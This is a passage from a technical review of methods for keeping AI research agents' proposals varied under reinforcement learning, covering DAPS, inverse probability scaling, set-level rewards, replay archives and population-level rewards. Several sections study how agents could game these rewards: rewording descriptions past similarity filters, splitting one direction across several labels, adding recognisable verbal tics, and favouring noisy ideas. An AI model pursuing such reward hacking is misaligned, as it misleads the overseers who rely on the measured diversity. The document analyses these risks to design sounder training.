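The industrial test is more informative because it used a working system. A coding agent implemented a larger model's proposals and retrained the recommender to see whether each one lowered its prediction error. The top proposal succeeded for 68% of prompts without SPOD and 69% with it. At least one of the top three succeeded for 79% of prompts without SPOD and 83% with it. This suggests that variety helps when a laboratory can try several ideas, though Zou and colleagues give no margin of error for the four-point gain.

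### Choosing which proposals to run

A laboratory can also leave the reward alone and change which proposals it tries. He and colleagues built such a system, called DAPS (Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling), for their autonomous research loops. At each step, the model writes several candidate edits and the loop runs one of them. The chance of choosing a candidate from category c is proportional to

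(p_c)^(−1/τ)

where p_c is the category's share of the last 20 accepted edits and τ is a setting that the team fixed at 1. If half of those edits changed the optimizer and 5% changed the data, a data edit is ten times as likely to be chosen as an optimizer edit.

Before choosing an edit, the loop discards any candidate whose description has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to one of the last 200 accepted edits. Every ten iterations, a validation gate compares the gain on the loop's own metric with the gain on separate tests. If the difference is too large, the loop returns to the last version that passed and notifies the model of the rollback. Rollbacks happened about three times per run.

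With all three parts in place, the number of active clusters fell by 21%, compared with 68% in the unmodified loop. By iteration 300, the effective number of mechanisms was about 5.5 with the three parts and 3.3 without them. The modified loop kept 98% of its gain on the chosen metric.

The share of that gain that carried over to tests no part of the loop ever used also rose, from 41% to 74%. On the reasoning task, the held-out gain was about 8.5 percentage points, roughly twice what either the unmodified loop or random selection achieved. The 8.5-point figure may be slightly too high because the gate had access to the tests behind it.

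The category weights and the similarity filter achieve most of this improvement without the gate. Together they limited the fall in the number of clusters to 28% and raised the share of the gain that carried over to the unused tests to 67%, compared with 62% for the gate alone. Because the weights and the filter don't use outside tests, this is some of the best evidence that narrow proposals caused part of the loop's poor transfer. The evidence comes from small training tasks with three to five runs each.

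DAPS is hard to game because it doesn't update the model. Claude had no way to learn over many runs that a reworded description gets past the filter. A policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the same loop could learn to reword its descriptions this way.

A simpler version reserves part of each round for new ideas. In the evolutionary search by Si and colleagues, the first round after the initial batch used half the prompts to have the model combine the best ideas so far and half to request completely new ones. The researchers then reduced the share for new ideas from round to round. Claude-4.5-Opus kept finding better solutions, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early, so reserving room for new ideas doesn't guarantee that a model will produce good ones. The researchers didn't test the same search without the reserved share.

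### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

To stop common outcomes from receiving larger updates than rare ones, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. In their simplified policy, if training treats that divisor as a fixed number, the adjustable number z_k behind outcome k changes at the rate

r_k − p_k Σ_j r_j

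This is zero when p_k = r_k / Σ_j r_j, so the policy settles where each outcome's share is proportional to its reward.

In the earlier example, directions A to D had rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Under this rule, they would end up with 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the proposals. The effective number of directions is almost 4, compared with 1.7 at the KL-penalised optimum. But the expected reward is 0.51, lower than the 0.53 the agent earned before any training, because the rule maintains variety by continuing to put effort into the worse directions.

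The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If five of eight proposals are attention ideas that each score 0.6, each gets a scaled reward of 0.6 / 0.625 = 0.96. A lone optimizer idea has a frequency of 0.125, so its scaled reward is higher than theirs if its original score is above 0.12. Sinha and colleagues limit this effect by setting a minimum for the divisor.

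The gains are large on tasks with many equally valid answers. In HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must list every hypothesis consistent with some observations, the share of valid hypotheses the model listed rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 evaluations, the number of distinct molecules scoring above a high threshold rose from 418 to 1,580.

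The gains depend on group size. With groups of four, the model found only 18% of the causal graphs, barely more than with plain GRPO. With groups of 16 or more, it found between 26% and 44%, but the share did not rise steadily as groups grew.

Sinha and colleagues didn't test the method on research agents, and it wouldn't transfer directly. A program can tell whether two causal graphs are the same, but two research proposals almost never have identical text. If every proposal in a group of eight counted as a separate outcome, the method would multiply all eight rewards by eight, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel the change. The method would need labels that group proposals into families, and an agent could exploit those labels. If it learned to present direction D under four different labels, each label would earn its own share, and D would rise from 20% of proposals to 50%.

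### Rewarding a set of proposals

A set-level reward scores several proposals together. The simplest version gives the whole set the score of its best member. In the earlier example of safe ideas that always score 0.45 and ambitious ones that score 0.60 a quarter of the time, average reward favoured the safe ideas. If the agent instead earns the best score in a set of eight, the comparison is different:

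| Set of eight | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Eight safe ideas | 0.45 |
| Eight ambitious ideas | 0.54 |
| Seven ambitious ideas and one safe idea | 0.58 |

Rewarding a set of eight ideas by its best score favors a mixed set, and no one has to define what makes two ideas different. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind on reasoning problems with checkable answers in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. In research, this reward has a weakness because scores are noisy and the best of eight is partly luck. An agent could get a higher reward by proposing ideas whose measured results vary a lot from run to run, even if their real effects don't.

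Other set-level rewards measure difference explicitly. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of attempts on both success and variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. It uses a trained classifier to decide which answers to a prompt are essentially the same, then multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how distinct the answer is.

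Multiplying an idea's quality and distinctness scores is safer than adding them. A familiar good idea might score 0.7 for quality and 0.2 for distinctness, while an unusual bad one scores 0.1 and 0.9. The bad idea ranks higher if the scores are added (1.0 to 0.9), but the good one ranks higher if they are multiplied (0.14 to 0.09).

Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, from *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives extra weight to correct answers that use an uncommon strategy. A language model groups the attempts at a problem by strategy, and attempts in larger groups get less weight. This resembles inverse probability scaling, but it can recognise when two differently worded solutions use the same strategy. Like DARLING and the polychromic objectives, it was developed for tasks other than proposing research.

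In the one comparable attempt on a research agent, Si and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between ideas to the reward from executed experiments, but stopped the run early without seeing clear gains. This is discouraging, though a longer run or a different measure of similarity might have produced different results.

### Practising old successes

Rewards based on the current group can't protect a direction that has dropped out of it. d'Aliberti and colleagues deal with this by storing one correct example of each distinct solution that the model finds to a training problem. Besides its ordinary reinforcement learning, the model regularly trains on the stored examples, with the loss

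L = −(1/n) Σ_c ln π(e_c) / |e_c|

where n is the number of stored solutions, π(e_c) is the probability that the model assigns to example e_c, and |e_c| is the example's length in tokens. Each solution counts equally, whether the model found it once or a thousand times.

The team tested two versions, each adding this replay to a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Both raised accuracy and diversity on average at three model sizes. With the smallest model, the version called Re:Max solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and had 1.9 times the effective number of distinct correct solutions. Some of that gain may come from Re:Max's different underlying algorithm rather than from the replay.

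The comparison also included several of the rarity and set-level rewards from other research groups, and these tended to help on particular tasks. For example, GAPO rewards answers that are uncommon within a group, and on a problem about combining ingredients its effective number of solutions was 2.9 times that of its control. No method matched replay across all five kinds of task. The comparison used a very small model and d'Aliberti and colleagues' own benchmark, so it doesn't settle which approach is best.

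Weighting solutions equally preserved more variety than replaying them in proportion to how often the model had found them, which yielded about 0.6 fewer distinct solutions per problem on graph colouring. A strong KL penalty was an alternative, but it could only preserve the variety the starting model already had, and on average it reduced accuracy more.

Replay can only preserve what the model finds. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four of them in 512 attempts, so an archive built from its attempts would start almost empty.

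Research also differs from these puzzles because repeating a solution has little value. Training an agent to reproduce last year's successful interpretability project could keep it proposing new interpretability work, or could teach it to propose the same project again. Nobody appears to have tested which would happen. An archive of past successes also leaves out research agendas that haven't produced any yet.

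### Rewarding agents for differing from one another

All these methods can make a single agent's proposals more varied, but a hundred agents trained the same way may all learn the same mixture of directions. That does no harm as long as the mixture is broad, though it leaves all the agents dependent on the same list of families and the same scores. Population-level rewards instead make each agent's reward depend on what the other agents do.

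One option is to reward an agent for its marginal contribution. If V is the value of all the agents' results together and V₋ᵢ is the value without agent i, the agent earns

Dᵢ = V − V₋ᵢ

In the earlier example with ten agents and two agendas, a reward for individual success sent all ten to A. A reward for marginal contribution would send the tenth to B, where it would add about eight times as much to the laboratory's chance of success as it would on A.

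This reward is difficult to apply to actual results. If two agents succeed, each earns zero because the laboratory would still have had a success without it. When many agents work on A, almost none of them earns anything, and they could all leave A at once. Calculating expected contributions avoids the problem but requires estimates of how likely each agenda is to succeed, which nobody in alignment knows.

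In *Winner Takes It All*, Grinsztajn, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2023) used a related rule to train populations of agents on combinatorial problems such as planning delivery routes. Only the best agent on each problem learns from it, so agents come to specialise in different problems. The size of the update depends on the best agent's lead over the runner-up. The rule requires scores that are comparable across agents. A laboratory would have such scores for agents working on different ways of preventing jailbreaks, but not for comparing an agent working on interpretability with one working on control.

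Another option is to reward agents for being recognisable. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues trained simulated robots to behave in such a way that a classifier could tell which of many numbered skills they were using. For M research agents, the equivalent reward for agent i when it proposes direction k would be

log₂(M × q(i | k))

where q(i | k) is the classifier's probability that a proposal in direction k came from agent i. If the classifier is accurate, the average of this reward is exactly the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents. With ten agents, five proposing only A and five only B, each agent earns log₂(10 × 0.2), or one bit.

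If the classifier reads the full text, an agent could exploit this reward through a verbal habit, such as beginning every plan with an unusual phrase, which would make it easy to recognise without changing its research. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a direction is good, so it has to be combined with a measure of quality.

Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015), divides the possible solutions into cells according to features chosen in advance and keeps the best solution found in each cell. A version for research might have a cell for every combination of agenda and type of method, so a modest result in agent foundations wouldn't have to beat a strong one in iterative alignment to be kept.

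Of these population-level ideas, the one behind MAP-Elites has come closest to use in research. AlphaEvolve (2025), Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, stores its programs in a database based partly on MAP-Elites. But AlphaEvolve searches with fixed language models and doesn't train agents to differ.

Population-based training could further reduce the diversity of research directions. In the standard version, from Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), many models train in parallel, and copies of the stronger ones periodically replace the weaker ones. If one shared judge scored all the agents, copies of the highest-scoring agent would gradually replace the others.

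Researchers have also used prompts to make agents differ. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave a team of agents the backgrounds of a published paper's real authors, including their research interests and earlier publications. The agents criticised and refined ideas over several rounds of literature search. Chen and Zhang report more diverse and more novel ideas than earlier systems produced. But their system also lets the model choose from ten methods of scientific discovery, so the mixed backgrounds may not be the main cause. The agents' weights never change, and nothing in the method would stop reward training from making the agents more alike.

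Using different models is another way to vary a population of agents. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that responses from two independent models covered more distinct solutions than responses from either alone, because the models had converged on different answers. Giving each agent its own judge during training is meant to have the same effect, but this depends on the judges' preferences actually differing.

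A laboratory could also set quotas by fixing the number of agents or training prompts for each agenda. Each proposal would then compete only with others in the same agenda, and the laboratory wouldn't need to estimate each agenda's average score, whereas SPOD estimates an average for each method family. The weak-to-strong experiment came closest to testing this by assigning agents starting directions, but it didn't train them on the score. None of the experiments described here trains research agents with quotas, assigned judges or a reward for differing from other agents.

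### Ideas that differ only in name

Nearly every method that rewards difference needs a way to decide which ideas are different, and agents can learn to satisfy it with superficial changes. In the speedrun test, the model starts each proposal with a tag for its method family, but the tag doesn't always match the content. One proposal, from the model before GRPO, has the architecture tag but suggests "merged batched attention with gradient attention".

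Zou and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the labels by relabelling the same proposals with two simpler programs. With the original labels, the largest family's share was 28.6 percentage points lower under SPOD than under GRPO. With the simpler programs' labels, the difference was only 17.0 and 11.8 points. The simpler programs probably make more mistakes, which would make a real difference look smaller. But the difference would also shrink if SPOD had trained the model to use a wider range of tags than its ideas justified.

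They also retrained the model with deliberately wrong labels. When 30% of labels were wrong, the largest family's share was still only 35.7%. At 80%, where the labels carried no information, the share returned to about the level of plain GRPO, and when every label was wrong it reached 86.2%. SPOD therefore tolerates a good deal of random error, but this result doesn't show that it tolerates errors an agent learns to cause, because those occur where they raise the agent's reward.

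A laboratory could inspect the agent's code, as He and colleagues did, or use a second labeller, excluded from the reward, only to check whether measured variety is real. Neither method helps much with a theoretical agenda, because the written argument is itself the research.

The other risk is that pursuing variety will produce worthless ideas. D'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by storing only solutions that a program has verified. They warn that more solutions aren't always better, because even a valid one may be risky or costly. DARLING multiplies its quality and diversity scores, so a worthless idea gets almost no reward for being unusual.

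For alignment agendas, both protections would depend on a judge's opinion of quality, which may have caused the narrowing. If a shared judge gives theoretical work 0.1 for quality when it deserves 0.6, multiplying quality by distinctness gives even the most original theoretical proposal at most 0.1. Quotas would protect the agenda from that low score, but the agents assigned to it would still learn from the same judge which theoretical work is good.
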